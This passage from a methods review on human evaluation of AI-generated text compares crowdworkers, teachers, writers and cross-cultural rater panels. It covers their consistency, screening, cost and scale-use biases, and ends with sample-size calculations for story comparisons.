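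The teachers did not repeat the task on different days, so their stability can't be compared directly with the crowdworkers'. The closest available comparison is between the two panels of teachers. The Upwork teachers scored GPT-2's stories 0.26 points higher on coherence and 0.48 higher on relevance than the first panel did. These gaps are at least as large as those between the crowdworkers' scores on three different days. The difference in coherence between the two kinds of story was more consistent, at 0.65 points with one panel and 0.56 with the other. Three teachers are too few to establish a system's absolute score, but they can still compare systems if the same panel scores all of them.

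### Raters who contradict themselves

New workers took part each day, so those runs can't show how consistent any one person is. The study's only direct evidence of individual consistency is the 20% of disputed cases in which one of the two teachers contradicted their own earlier score. The paper's appendix instead describes this 20% as cases in which the two teachers came to agree. If the appendix is right, the figure leaves out cases in which a teacher changed their score but the two still disagreed, so the true rate of self-contradiction on those stories was higher.

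Other studies have had crowdworkers or experts repeat their judgements, but the two groups never did the same task. When crowdworkers in Tang and colleagues' study rescored summaries after a week, their scores changed by 0.92 points on a 5-point scale, nearly a quarter of its range. In Zouhar and colleagues' study, professional translators' scores changed by 8 to 14 points on a 100-point scale. The professionals appear more consistent, but they also marked each error before scoring, which would make any rater more consistent.

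Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues argue in *Position* (2026) that some ratings used to train language models reflect no real preference. In two existing datasets, they looked for people who had rated nearly the same thing twice. In PRISM, where people scored chatbot answers from 0 to 100, the two scores were at least 15 points apart in 136 of 683 such pairs. In PluriHarms, people scored how harmful a request was. When two requests differed only in wording, 71% of the paired scores were within 15 points and 17% were more than 30 points apart. One person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded version.

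The researchers then examined 44 pairs from PRISM in which one person had scored the same answer at least 15 points apart. They attributed 25 of these to the rater having no opinion. One person, for example, scored the same reply to a greeting 10, 50 and 100. They attributed another 14 to opinions formed on the spot. For example, one rater gave a neutral answer about whether a celebrity is a good role model 87 and then 54, perhaps because it first seemed balanced and then evasive. The researchers inferred these explanations from the content, since nobody asked the raters. The 44 pairs also can't show how common inconsistent scoring is, because the researchers picked them for being inconsistent.

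A story gives a reader more to judge than a greeting does. But a rater who has to choose between two competent, forgettable stories may have about as little basis for a preference as one comparing two greetings, and will still pick one.

Age, politics, personality and similar traits explained almost none of the differences in consistency between raters, and inconsistency persisted among people who had passed attention checks. An evaluator therefore can't hire consistent raters based on their background and has to measure consistency directly, by including some stories twice.

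However, dropping inconsistent raters can change the result. In PluriHarms, the more consistent half of the raters scored requests 13 points more harmful on average, and removing the least consistent raters reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues take this as a sign that inconsistency biases the data. The pattern may partly be an effect of the scale, because someone who gives nearly everything 100 has little room to be inconsistent. A rater who gives every story a 4 is also perfectly consistent, but those scores don't show which stories are better. A consistency check should therefore be paired with a check that the rater can tell a good story from a bad one.

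### Two groups of readers, two winners

The teachers and crowdworkers agreed that stories by GPT-2, a model now long out of date, were not better than human ones. With newer models, experts and crowdworkers can disagree about which text is better. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) had 28 writers from leading American master's programmes in creative writing imitate 50 well-known authors in excerpts of up to 450 words. The 2024 models GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro did the same from identical instructions, which included 20 sample passages by the author being imitated.

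Readers then saw a human and a machine excerpt without knowing which was which. In one task they chose the better written excerpt, and in the other they chose the one closer to the author's style, with an original passage for comparison. They could not declare a tie. Three of the 28 writers and 19 general readers (21 in the second part of the study) judged each pair. Writers never judged pairs containing their own work. The 516 general readers all had college degrees and were recruited through Prolific, an online platform for research participants.

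In that second part, the researchers *fine-tuned* GPT-4o, meaning they trained it further on a narrow set of texts. They made a separate version for each of 30 living authors, using the author's complete works except the passages that the writers had imitated.

| | Instructions only: style | Instructions only: quality | Fine-tuned: style | Fine-tuned: quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained writers choosing the machine's excerpt | 29% | 27% | 74% | 58% |
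| General readers choosing the machine's excerpt | 51% | 57% | 80% | 70% |
| Fleiss' kappa, trained writers | 0.58 | 0.41 | 0.54 | 0.67 |
| Fleiss' kappa, general readers | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.26 | 0.12 |

The percentages for the first part follow from the paper's odds ratios, which are easy to misread. Each ratio divides the odds of choosing the machine's excerpt by the odds of choosing the human one, which squares the ordinary odds. Among trained writers, the ratio for quality was 0.13, which corresponds to a win rate of 26.5% for the machine, since (0.265/0.735)² is 0.13. The trained writers therefore preferred the human excerpt a little less than three times out of four, although the paper describes ratios of this size as six- to eightfold preferences for human writing.

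Before fine-tuning, trained writers clearly preferred the human text for quality, while general readers preferred the machine text by a narrow but statistically significant margin, so hiring only one group would have changed the conclusion. After fine-tuning, both groups preferred the machine text, general readers more strongly. The trained writers' preference on quality is the least certain of the four, with a confidence interval equivalent to roughly 52% to 63%. This interval is probably too narrow, because it doesn't account for the 90 fine-tuned pairs using only 30 machine excerpts.

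After fine-tuning, agreement among the trained writers rose for quality but fell slightly for style, although the paper says that agreement rose. General readers agreed more about style than before fine-tuning, but still much less than the trained writers did. For comparison, the three professionals who judged 500 pairs of stories in *Rubric Curriculum RL* (Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) reached a kappa of 0.548.

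A kappa of 0.08 looks like noise, but the general readers' choices were not random as a group. If kappa stands in for the reliability of one reader, the average of $k$ readers has a reliability of about

$$\frac{k\,\kappa}{1 + (k-1)\,\kappa}$$

For quality in the first part, this gives 0.62 for 19 general readers and 0.68 for three trained writers. The two groups' verdicts on each pair were therefore about equally repeatable, but the general readers often reached a different verdict from the trained writers.

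### Sharper eyes or a shared taste

One explanation for such results is that experts notice flaws that crowdworkers miss. Some of the differences in these studies have little to do with taste. For example, a story that ignores its prompt is less relevant, and the teachers caught this better than crowdworkers who saw one kind of story at a time. In the study by Wu and Aji, people with master's degrees ranked short correct answers above longer ones with major errors, and crowdworkers did the reverse. If this explanation is right, agreement among experts is a sign of accuracy, and a general reader's vote is a weaker measure of the same quality.

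The rival explanation for agreement among experts is that they have read the same books and attended the same workshops, so they share a taste and agree on matters where other readers legitimately differ. The professional humorists in the study by Zhou and colleagues agreed with one another more often than with the public's ranking of cartoon captions. On this view, a panel of experts precisely measures experts' preferences, which other readers may not share.

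Chakrabarty and colleagues ran every excerpt through Pangram, a program that estimates whether a machine wrote a text. Among the excerpts written from instructions alone, trained writers were less likely to choose those that Pangram scored as more machine-like, and the density of clichés statistically accounted for about a sixth of this effect. General readers did not penalize such excerpts. After fine-tuning, Pangram flagged only 3% of the machine excerpts, down from 97%, and the trained writers' aversion largely disappeared. These results fit two explanations. General readers may not notice clichés, or they may notice them and not mind, while writers who have seen a lot of machine prose may have learned to dislike its style.

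The trained writers who judged the excerpts had also written all the human ones. None judged their own, but they may have favoured prose by people with the same schooling. This bias can't have been decisive, since they later preferred the fine-tuned model's excerpts to their colleagues'. The general readers also responded to style. They chose the model's excerpt as the closer imitation 51% of the time before it was trained on the author's books, and 80% of the time afterwards.

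Marco, Gonzalo and Fresno (2025), in *The Reader is the Metric*, argue that lay and expert readers differ in taste. They pooled five datasets in which 101 readers had judged 1,471 human and machine stories. For each reader, they trained a model to predict which of two stories the reader would score higher, using 17 measurable features such as sentence length, vocabulary, range of topics and changes of mood. They then grouped readers by which features mattered most in their models, without using any information about who was an expert. One of the two resulting groups consisted mainly of lay readers, for whom sentence structure, vocabulary and ease of reading counted most. The other consisted mainly of critics and professional writers, for whom variety of topics, rhythm, rhetoric and emotional movement counted more. Literature students fell into both groups.

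The preference for machine stories also varied widely between datasets: 57.6% among business students, 23.0% among literature students, and 13.1% and 2.2% in two panels of critics and writers. But each group read different stories. The business students compared stories by a small model with stories by average writers, while the panel with the 2.2% figure compared stories by early chatbots with stories from *The New Yorker*. Most readers would probably have preferred the *New Yorker* stories too.

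The grouping has the same weakness. A feature can predict a reader's choices only if it varies in the stories that reader saw. In one dataset, every human story was by the novelist Patricio Pron and every machine story was by GPT-4. Any feature that distinguished Pron from GPT-4 would seem to explain the choices of a reader who preferred Pron, even if the reader didn't care about it. The two groups may therefore partly reflect which dataset each reader saw. Chakrabarty and colleagues offer stronger evidence that reader groups differ, because both of their groups judged the same pairs.

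An experiment could help show whether experts notice more than general readers or just have different tastes. General readers would choose between two stories, read an expert's comment on a flaw in their choice, and choose again. Many should change their minds if the expert had noticed something they missed, but they should keep their original choice if the difference is one of taste. Some people would defer to any confident comment, so as a control, other readers would see an equally confident criticism of the other story.

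Until someone runs such a test, the choice of raters should depend on the purpose of the evaluation. A publisher of popular fiction who wants to know which system its customers will enjoy should ask many people like them. A team that wants to find out where a system's plots fail will learn more from a few editors. Where both questions matter, the evaluator should report the two groups' results separately, because an average would reflect a mix of readers whose proportions nobody chose.

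### Screening crowdworkers

Evaluators who hire crowdworkers can improve on the typical result, but the filters that platforms offer are not enough. Mechanical Turk lets employers require a minimum number of completed tasks and a minimum approval rate, but employers rarely reject work. Karpinska and colleagues cite an estimate that 95% of workers have an approval rate of at least 98%. When they required 99% approval and 10,000 completed tasks, 35% of ratings still came from workers who were too fast.

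Alpha for grammar rose from 0.08 to 0.21 after ordinary worker qualifications were added, but it was −0.03 on the second day, when different workers met the same requirements. Because identical runs varied this much, the first improvement may have been due to chance.

A test on the task itself works better. Xie, Cohn and Lau (2023), in *The Next Chapter*, compared GPT-3 with five older story generators. They asked 100 applicants to score seven short stories, including one by a person and one by a program that picks each word based on the two before it. Only ten applicants passed the test, which required an average score of at least 3.5 out of 5 for the human story and no more than 2 for the program's garbled one. The researchers' own colleagues, none from an English-speaking country, gave the two stories 4.5 and 1.4 on average.

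Workers who passed then scored stories by all the systems, with two control stories in each batch. Separately, 15 university volunteers, nearly all doctoral students, scored a different sample. Both groups rated GPT-3 far above the older systems and level with or above the human stories on most criteria. However, the crowdworkers found the human news stories more interesting, while the volunteers slightly preferred GPT-3's. A crowdworker's scores correlated more closely with those of the other two raters than a volunteer's did in 14 of 15 combinations of criterion and story type, and the two groups tied in the other.

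The volunteers were proficient readers but not writing experts, and GPT-3 often led the older systems by a full point or more. The study therefore shows that screened crowdworkers can match careful amateurs when the systems differ widely in quality. Xie and colleagues still recommend professional authors or English teachers for more reliable results.

Selecting workers for agreement risks choosing people who agree with one another without being correct, as happened with news summaries in *A Needle in a Haystack* (Zhang, Mille and colleagues, 2022). Two hundred crowdworkers learned six criteria and took a test scored against the researchers' answers. Sixty-two missed an attention check, a highlighted instruction to ignore the task and select specific answers. Twenty-six workers did well enough to continue to a second stage of ten longer tasks, and 12 finished. The best-matched pair among these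 12 had a kappa of 0.55, compared with 0.27 for the best-matched pair among three researchers. This comparison favours the workers, because their best pair came from 66 possible pairs and the researchers' came from only three. More importantly, the workers matched expert judgements on part of the data less well than the researchers had hoped.

For stories, it is safer to test applicants on pairs with an obvious answer, such as a coherent story and the same story with its paragraphs shuffled. Someone who clicks at random has a 1 in 32 chance of getting five such pairs right. Testing applicants on close pairs, scored against the evaluator's own preferences, would select people who share the evaluator's taste.

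### Time checks and training

The working time that Mechanical Turk reports is misleading because workers often accept many tasks at once and then do them in turn. Karpinska and colleagues calculated the true times by measuring the time between consecutive submissions. One worker had a recorded average of 360 seconds per story, but a true average of 22 seconds and a median of 13. The median is more informative because a single long break can distort the average.

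The minimum time should depend on the length of the text. At a plausible adult reading speed of 240 words a minute, a 150-word story takes about 38 seconds, so a 40-second minimum requires little more than one reading. Chakrabarty and colleagues excluded general readers who spent less than 30 seconds on a comparison, but reading two 450-word excerpts would take nearly four minutes, so their limit catches only people who read almost nothing. The researchers also required two or three sentences of explanation for each choice, looked for explanations that were generic or contradicted the choice, and excluded anyone whose explanations Pangram classified as machine-written. This last check matters more as workers gain access to chatbots that can do the whole task.

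The evaluator should set any limit for excluding raters before seeing which system would benefit, and report the result with and without the excluded raters.

Even honest raters need practice. All three teachers on the first panel said they needed 10 to 20 stories to settle on a standard, but most crowdworkers stopped after one or two. The evaluator can require a practice batch and leave its scores out of the analysis. The evaluator can also cap the number of stories per worker so that a few people don't dominate the results. With 600 ratings to collect and a cap of 30, at least 20 people will take part.

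Experts also need preparation. The teachers asked for a standard rubric and found GPT-2's stories harder to judge than human ones, taking 87 seconds on each GPT-2 story and 70 on each human one. They spent some of that time looking for an author's intention behind passages that had none. A short briefing on common faults in generated text might have helped, but it would also have revealed that machines had written some of the stories.

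### What the raters cost

Teachers cost less than one might expect. Karpinska and colleagues give these totals for three ratings of each of 200 stories:

| Raters | Total | Per rating | Per rating after removing 42% as too fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crowdworkers | $144.00 | $0.24 | $0.41 |
| Teachers the researchers knew | $187.50 | $0.31 | – |
| Teachers from Upwork | $262.50 | $0.44 | – |

Once the evaluator discards ratings from people who didn't read the texts, crowdworkers cost more per usable rating than the first panel and nearly as much as the second. These totals exclude the researchers' time for finding teachers and checking crowdworkers. Screening adds an upfront cost. Zhang and colleagues spent $514 to find their 12 workers, about $43 each, although an evaluator can hire the same people again.

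The better comparison is how clearly each group distinguishes the systems for the same money. Crowdworkers who scored both stories side by side cost about 21 cents per rating, including the platform's fee, and teachers from the first panel cost 50% more. To show the gap between human and GPT-2 stories as clearly as those teachers did, the crowdworkers would have needed about 2.4 times as many ratings for coherence, 2.0 times for relevance and 1.4 times for likability. The teachers were therefore better value on the first two criteria and about equal on the third. The Upwork teachers, who cost twice as much as the crowdworkers, were better value only on coherence. These estimates treat every rating as independent, which overstates how much evidence both groups provided, because three teachers supplied all the scores in each panel and a few crowdworkers supplied most of the crowd's scores.

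Creative writers charge far more than teachers. Chakrabarty and colleagues paid creative writers $7.50 per quality judgement and $10 per style judgement, so three quality judgements of one pair cost $22.50. General readers earned about $15 an hour. If reading two excerpts and explaining a choice took five minutes, judgements from 19 general readers would cost about $24 per pair before platform fees and be about as reliable as those from the three writers.

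## Raters from different countries and cultures

Suppose readers in one country give a set of stories an average of 4.0 out of 5, and readers in another give the same stories 3.4. The second group may have read the stories in a foreign language and missed part of them. They may like the stories just as much but score more severely. Or they may like them less because their tastes or values differ. An evaluator who can't distinguish these explanations doesn't know whether to change the raters, the format or the stories.

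### What a ranking removes

Differences in scale use are the easiest to remove. Let $u_i$ be a reader's opinion of story $i$, and suppose readers in country $g$ turn opinions into ratings by

$$y_i = a_g u_i + b_g$$

where $b_g$ is higher in countries with lenient raters and $a_g$, which is always positive, is larger where raters spread their scores more widely. The ratings of stories A and B then differ by $a_g(u_A - u_B)$. The better-liked story gets the higher rating in every country, so rankings come out the same whatever the values of $a_g$ and $b_g$.

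In this example, readers in three countries have identical opinions of the stories. Those in country Y double each score's distance from the midpoint of 3, and those in country Z score each story half a point lower.

| | Shared opinion | Country X | Country Y | Country Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Story A | 4.0 | 4.0 | 5.0 | 3.5 |
| Story B | 3.5 | 3.5 | 4.0 | 3.0 |
| Average | 3.75 | 3.75 | 4.5 | 3.25 |
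| Preferred story | A | A | A | A |

Y's average is 1.25 points higher than Z's, although all the readers agree about the texts. If only Z's readers had scored A and only Y's had scored B, B would have scored higher than A, 4.0 to 3.5.

Having readers in every country score both stories prevents that mistake. But a country whose readers spread their scores widely still has more influence on a combined average, just as an individual rater with widely spread scores does.

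A ranking doesn't correct for poor command of the language, because a reader who misses the irony in a story may rank it too low. It also doesn't remove differences in taste over which story is better. But it does remove real differences in how much readers like the stories overall. If Z's readers truly liked both stories half a point less, their rankings would be the same, so an evaluator who wants to know whether either story is good enough for Z has to ask separately.

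### Lower scores from outside English-speaking countries

Karpinska and colleagues ran their evaluation of 200 human-written stories three times with crowdworkers living in the United States, Canada, the United Kingdom, Australia or New Zealand. They then repeated it with crowdworkers from countries where English is not the main language, using the same requirements for approval rate and number of completed tasks.

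| | Grammar | Coherence | Relevance | Likability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English-speaking countries, average scores on three days | 3.86–4.00 | 3.92–4.11 | 3.46–3.71 | 3.37–3.73 |
| Other countries, average score | 3.82 | 3.45 | 3.25 | 3.32 |
| Other countries, Krippendorff's alpha | 0.03 | −0.01 | 0.03 | −0.09 |

Only the coherence score differs from the earlier runs by clearly more than the ordinary variation between days. The score of 3.45 is 0.47 points below the lowest of the three earlier runs, which differed from one another by at most 0.19. For relevance, the gap is 0.21, but the earlier runs differed by 0.25. Workers from English-speaking countries agreed just as poorly on the second day, so the near-zero alphas are not specific to these countries.

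The lower coherence score has several possible explanations. A reader with limited English may miss the link between two sentences and conclude that there isn't one. Stricter scoring or unfamiliarity with the kind of fiction that Reddit users write would also lower the average, and careless workers would pull it towards the middle of the scale. The coherence scores were also more spread out, with a standard deviation of 1.19 compared with 0.94 to 0.98 in the earlier runs. Guessing or a mixture of good and poor readers could cause this, but uniform strictness alone would not.

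The researchers did not test the workers' English, and they grouped many countries together, so the experiment can't separate the effects of language and culture. It also covered only human-written stories, and workers who score everything lower might still have placed human stories above GPT-2's.

A better experiment would give workers the shuffled-paragraph test, suggested earlier for screening, in both English and their first language. Workers who pick the coherent version in their first language but not in English have trouble with English. If they pick it in both languages but still score coherent stories lower than other groups do, the more likely cause is their taste or how they use the scale.

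Karpinska and colleagues recommend restricting English tasks to English-speaking countries, but they note that many workers use virtual private networks to get around such limits. Location is also only a rough guide to reading ability. Restricting by country excludes fluent readers in India and Nigeria and admits poor readers in the United States. A short reading test measures reading ability directly.

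### Response styles in surveys

Most evidence on scale use across countries comes from surveys of attitudes and behaviour. Researchers distinguish three main *response styles*: choosing the end points of a scale (extreme responding), agreeing with statements regardless of their content (acquiescence), and choosing the midpoint. Ulitzsch, Henninger and Meiser (2024), in *Differences in response-scale usage are ubiquitous in cross-country comparisons*, point out that countries' average scores mix these habits with real differences. They raise this objection to a study that linked a country's modernization to how its people rated their experiences of love.

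*Identifying differences in the experience of (in)authenticity*, a psychological study of 523 people, found that cultural group (Western, South Asian, East Asian or South-East Asian) accounted for 9% of the variance in extreme responding and 11% in acquiescence. If the groups were equal in size, 9% would mean that a typical group's average lay about 0.3 standard deviations from the overall average. A rater's background is therefore a weak predictor of how that person uses a scale, but the group differences can still distort averages over hundreds of raters.

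*Clusters of cultures* cites research that found more acquiescence in Spain, Italy and Greece than in Germany, France and England. This matters most when raters are asked to agree or disagree with statements such as "the story is coherent". An evaluator can reduce the problem by asking instead how coherent the story is.

The pattern for extreme responding is less clear. *The Effect of Extreme Response and Non-extreme Response Styles* gives the example that Americans choose the end points of a scale more often than Japanese respondents. *Individual and culture level components of survey response styles* finds extreme responding most common in cultures that favour self-reliance. But *Cultural Bias in Parent Reports* describes a study of mothers that found more extreme answers in more collectivist settings. An evaluator therefore can't apply a standard correction for each country and has to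 measure how raters use the scale in the task itself.

Language affects scale use as well as comprehension. Survey research across 26 countries found that people chose the midpoint more often when the questionnaire was in English, and the end points more often when it was in their native language. Some extreme answers may also reflect confidence. According to *What if fully agree doesn't mean the same thing across cultures?* (2017), people who had learned more about differences between countries gave more extreme answers to questions about behaviour, probably because they were more certain of their answers.

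Harzing, Baldueza and colleagues (2009), in *Rating versus ranking*, compared two ways to reduce the effects of response style and questionnaire language, in studies of 1,965 undergraduates and 1,714 MBA students in 16 countries. Replacing 5-point scales with 7-point ones reduced both effects, but having students rank their top three solutions to short scenarios generally worked better. Part of that advantage is built in, because a ranking has no end points or midpoint to favour. The students' scale habits may well carry over to scoring stories, although they were not judging the quality of texts in these studies.

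Researchers can also correct scores after collecting them. The authenticity study normalised scores as described earlier, but used each cultural group's mean and standard deviation instead of each rater's. For stories, this would erase any real difference in how much the groups liked them, as ranking does.

### Real differences in preference

To show that people in different countries prefer different texts, researchers need choices, or scores converted into choices. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) had 1,500 people born in 75 countries talk to 21 language models and score up to four replies at a time with a slider. They acknowledge that such scores are harder to compare between people than rankings, so they counted which of two models each person had scored higher, treating small gaps as ties, and ranked the models from those results.

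The models' ranking depended on where participants came from. One model ranked seven places lower among participants in Asia than it did overall, another ranked seven places higher in Africa, and a third ranked four places lower in the United States. These are among the largest of many differences between regional and overall ranks, and some would occur by chance. Even random samples of 100 participants produced noticeably different rankings. Participants also chose their own topics, so a model may have ranked lower in a region because of what people there asked it.

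All the conversations in PRISM took place in English in late 2023, so the models are old and people who don't speak English are missing. *PLURAL* (2026), a newer dataset of preferences from several countries, also criticises PRISM for leaning heavily towards the West.

Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) ran a larger survey in local languages for *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*. They recruited nationally representative samples in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, 15,000 people in all. Each person read 20 everyday requests to a chatbot and chose the best of four replies to each. The researchers had selected three of the replies to express different values, which ranged from traditional and religious to secular on one dimension and from economic and physical security to individual self-expression on another.

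In every country, preferences centred on the balanced replies, but many people leaned clearly away from them, and sizeable numbers favoured each combination of values. A country's average therefore describes many of its readers poorly. Chance accounts for some of this spread. If the requests were evenly divided, each person made only about seven choices on each of these dimensions. Even if everyone chose at random among the three replies, their scores would have a standard deviation of about 0.15 on the study's 0-to-1 scale.

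Zhang and colleagues also found that ordinary sets of model replies can hide such differences. When models independently wrote four replies to the same request, only 15% of the sets on average included a traditional reply, and 30% included one that put security first. Asking a model for four replies with diverse values raised these shares to 60% and 53%. If two systems both write stories about a hero who defies the family to follow a dream, readers in different countries may agree on the better one because both stories express the same values. Including stories by local writers would give raters more to choose from.

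The researchers used the more varied replies to build the Community Alignment dataset, which contains 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the same five countries. Two thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English. For 2,582 prompts, at least ten people judged the same replies, so researchers can study disagreement about identical texts.

Havaldar, Rai and colleagues (2025), in *Culturally-Aware Conversations*, studied style more directly. They had a language model write 48 short conversations, each with five possible replies that varied in style, for example from proud to humble. They checked all 240 replies and made small edits to about 30. Raters from eight countries then picked the most appropriate reply. Nigerians favoured insisting that a guest accept food or a gift, and Americans favoured disclosing more about themselves. Scale use can't explain these differences,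 because raters chose a text instead of a number. But each country had only three raters, so one unusual person could shift a country's result. All the conversations were in English, and some raters may have chosen what seemed polite in English rather than what they would say at home.

### Different criteria within one language

Raters who share a language and much of a culture can still disagree sharply. In *Beyond Cultural Knowledge*, Altinisik, Mubarek and colleagues (2026) collected replies from six current models to 1,623 Arabic prompts on sensitive subjects such as religion, family and politics. Three native speakers scored each reply from 1 to 5 for cultural appropriateness and explained every score in writing. The raters came from Egypt, Sudan, Syria, Qatar and Algeria, and the three scoring a reply usually came from different regions.

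The intraclass correlation was 0.58. Each rater's scores correlated at 0.66 with the average of the other two, about as expected if 0.58 is the reliability of a single rater. The average of three raters would then have a reliability of about 0.81, enough for many comparisons between systems.

The researchers read the explanations for the 50 replies on which raters disagreed most, each of which had received both a 1 and a 5. A few scores contradicted the rater's own explanation, but in most cases both raters argued coherently from different criteria. Raters most often disagreed about whether a reply should take an explicit Arab-Islamic position or present several views evenly. They also disagreed about whether refusing to answer was proper restraint or evasion.

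One prompt asked for a story about a woman who splits an inheritance equally with her infant brother. One rater gave a 5 to all six models' stories because nothing in them conflicted with religion or culture. Two others gave a 1 because the story praised a division that contradicts Islamic inheritance rules. Ranking the six stories would not have shown this disagreement if each rater found all of them equally acceptable or unacceptable.

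These 50 replies are only about 0.5% of the total, and the researchers chose them because the disagreement was extreme. Careless errors or differences in strictness may matter more in the rest, since some raters were consistently more lenient than others. The study does not report scores by country, so it shows that Arabic speakers apply different criteria but not that the criteria differ by country.

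Gemini 3.1 and Fanar 2.0, a model built for Arabic, had almost the same average score (3.84 and 3.83), but the raters' explanations showed that they had different faults. Raters who gave Gemini a low score cited a secular or Western framing in 28% of cases and a factual or scriptural error in 6%. For Fanar, the shares were 6% and 29%. An evaluator choosing between them would need to know which fault matters more to the intended readers.

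### Stories in the readers' own language

Tonga, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs as Cultural Archives*, offer some evidence on whether raters agree more in their native language. Three small models wrote short stories about daily life in China, Indonesia and Egypt, both in English and in each country's language. Two native raters per country, who were also proficient in English, scored the stories from 1 to 10. The figures are correlations between the two raters:

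| | Cultural relevance | Fluency | Coherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| China, Chinese stories | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| China, English stories | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| Indonesia, Indonesian stories | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Indonesia, English stories | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Egypt, Arabic stories | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Egypt, English stories | 0.9 | 0.0 | 0.2 |

Tonga and colleagues suggest that raters differed in whether they preferred plain or elaborate English, and that local customs sound less natural in English. But the stories also differed in fluency. In Egypt, the average fluency scores for the English stories were all between 8.5 and 9.1. For the Arabic stories, they were about 2 for one model and above 5 for another, and raters can easily agree that a broken story is worse than a readable one.

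This difference in range could produce most of the gap by itself. Suppose each rater's error has a standard deviation of one point in both languages. The raters' scores will correlate at 0.9 if the quality of the stories has a standard deviation of three points, but at only 0.2 if that standard deviation is half a point. The Egyptian results fit this explanation, since the raters agreed closely on the cultural relevance of the English stories, where the averages ranged more widely, from 6.3 to 8.9.

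With only two raters per country, the figures may also reflect how closely those two people happened to agree. The best reason to use native-language stories is therefore validity. If the system will write for Indonesians in Indonesian, its English stories are the wrong sample to rate. Comparing scores across languages still can't show that readers in one country are harder to please, because the model may write much worse in one language than another.

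### Whether experts vary less across cultures

Training might make raters from different countries more alike, for example by teaching editors to look for the same faults. None of these studies tests this by having experts and ordinary readers from several countries judge the same texts. In the Arabic study, two raters gave a reply a 1 because they noticed an error about Islamic marriage law, while a third missed it and gave a 5. More expertise would probably have reduced that disagreement. But raters with evident religious knowledge also gave opposite scores to an answer about whether God creates evil.

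Ratings from small expert panels can look stable across cultures because the panels include few cultures. The trained writers who judged literary imitations all came from leading American programmes, and the experts who judged paintings all specialised in Chinese painting. Their agreement is little evidence of how editors in Cairo or São Paulo would judge.

The size of the problem depends on how much tastes differ between cultures. Let $\sigma_C^2$ be the variance in how different cultures receive a text, and $\sigma_P^2$ the variance from personal taste and momentary error. If $n$ raters come in equal numbers from $G$ cultures, the variance of the error in estimating the average opinion across many cultures is

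$$\frac{\sigma_C^2}{G} + \frac{\sigma_P^2}{n}$$

Suppose the variance between countries, $\sigma_C^2$, is 0.2 and the variance from personal taste and error, $\sigma_P^2$, is 0.6. Twelve raters from one country give an error variance of 0.2 + 0.05, or 0.25. Three raters from each of four countries give 0.05 + 0.05, or 0.10. The panel from one country will look more stable than it is, because if the evaluator repeats the study with 12 new raters from the same country, only the 0.05 from personal taste and error will vary.

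*CARE* (Guo, Naous and colleagues, 2025) shows that small panels can agree closely. Native speakers scored model answers to questions about Chinese, Arab and Japanese culture, and other native speakers rescored a sample. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.84 for the Chinese questions, 0.86 for the Arab and 0.92 for the Japanese. The Arab figure compares one additional rater with an original panel of two. Agreement was easier because many questions concerned facts, proverbs or everyday customs, and because the answers came from both weak and strong models. These figures therefore don't contradict the lower agreement in the Arabic study, which drew on more countries and more divisive subjects.

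A researcher could test whether experts vary less across countries than ordinary readers do by recruiting editors and ordinary readers in each of several countries and having everyone compare the same stories. The researcher would then measure how much win rates differ between countries within each group, after allowing for chance. High agreement among editors within one country would not show whether editors in different countries agree.

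### Recruiting and reporting by group

The evaluator should decide whose opinion matters before hiring raters. "Readers of Spanish" is too broad if the stories are for teenagers in Mexico. After defining the intended readers, the evaluator can set a quota for each group and check how well each rater knows the language.

In *MENLO*, Whitehouse, Ruder and colleagues (2025) had native speakers from the relevant regions rate replies in 47 language varieties. Applicants took a screening test, and raters received detailed rubrics with examples. They saw two replies in random order and scored each from 1 to 5. Agreement between raters, measured by alpha, averaged 0.84. One or two experts per language gave the raters feedback, which can correct misunderstandings but can also teach them to adopt one expert's taste.

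Every group of raters should judge the same texts from all the systems. Otherwise, the evaluator can't tell differences between countries from differences between texts. Asking raters for a short written reason can show whether a low opinion comes from a misreading or a different criterion.

Reports should give results by group before any overall figure. Suppose model A wins 60% of comparisons in Brazil and 40% in India. With equal numbers of raters, the overall win rate is 50%, but if 80% of the intended readers live in India and the rest in Brazil, weighting by readership gives 44%. A good average can also hide poor results for one group. Kirk and colleagues simulated letting small samples of Americans choose one model for everyone. Compared with representative samples, samples of 100 white participants chose models that suited the whole population slightly better but left non-white participants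 worse off.

The evaluator should choose the groups to compare in advance, because with enough ways of dividing the raters, some group will appear by chance to prefer a different system from the raters overall. The evaluator should also report differences within each group. If a country's raters split 55 to 45 between two systems, the country does not have a national preference in any useful sense, and choosing the majority's system will disappoint nearly half of the readers there.

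## How many texts, raters and judgements are needed

Even with the right raters, a study can be too small to show which system they prefer. Its precision depends on the number of prompts, raters and total judgements.

Let each judgement record A's lead over B on one prompt, according to one rater. With Likert ratings, the lead is the score for A's story minus the score for B's. With comparisons, a vote for A counts as 1 and a vote for B as 0, so the average is A's win rate. If the evaluator divides the work evenly, the variance of the average is

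$$\frac{\sigma_T^2}{n} + \frac{\sigma_R^2}{m} + \frac{\sigma_E^2}{N}$$

for $n$ prompts, $m$ raters and $N$ judgements. The text part, $\sigma_T^2$, arises because A writes the better story for some prompts and the worse one for others. The rater part, $\sigma_R^2$, arises because some raters like A's style more than others do. The residual, $\sigma_E^2$, combines a rater's taste for particular stories with momentary error. Strictness drops out because every rater judges both systems. Judd, Westfall and Kenny (2017), in *Experiments with More Than One Random Factor*, give the corresponding formulas for the designs that psychologists commonly use.

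Suppose A wins 60% of votes, so a single vote has a variance of 0.6 × 0.4, or 0.24. Assume that 0.06 of this comes from the texts, 0.01 from the raters and 0.17 from the residual. Each rater judges ten pairs, except in the last row, where three raters judge every pair.

| Pairs of stories | Votes per pair | Raters | Total votes | Standard error of the win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 10 | 100 | 5.7 points |
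| 100 | 3 | 30 | 300 | 3.9 points |
| 100 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 2.9 points |
| 100 | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 2.5 points |
| 300 | 1 | 30 | 300 | 3.3 points |
| 1,000 | 1 | 100 | 1,000 | 1.8 points |
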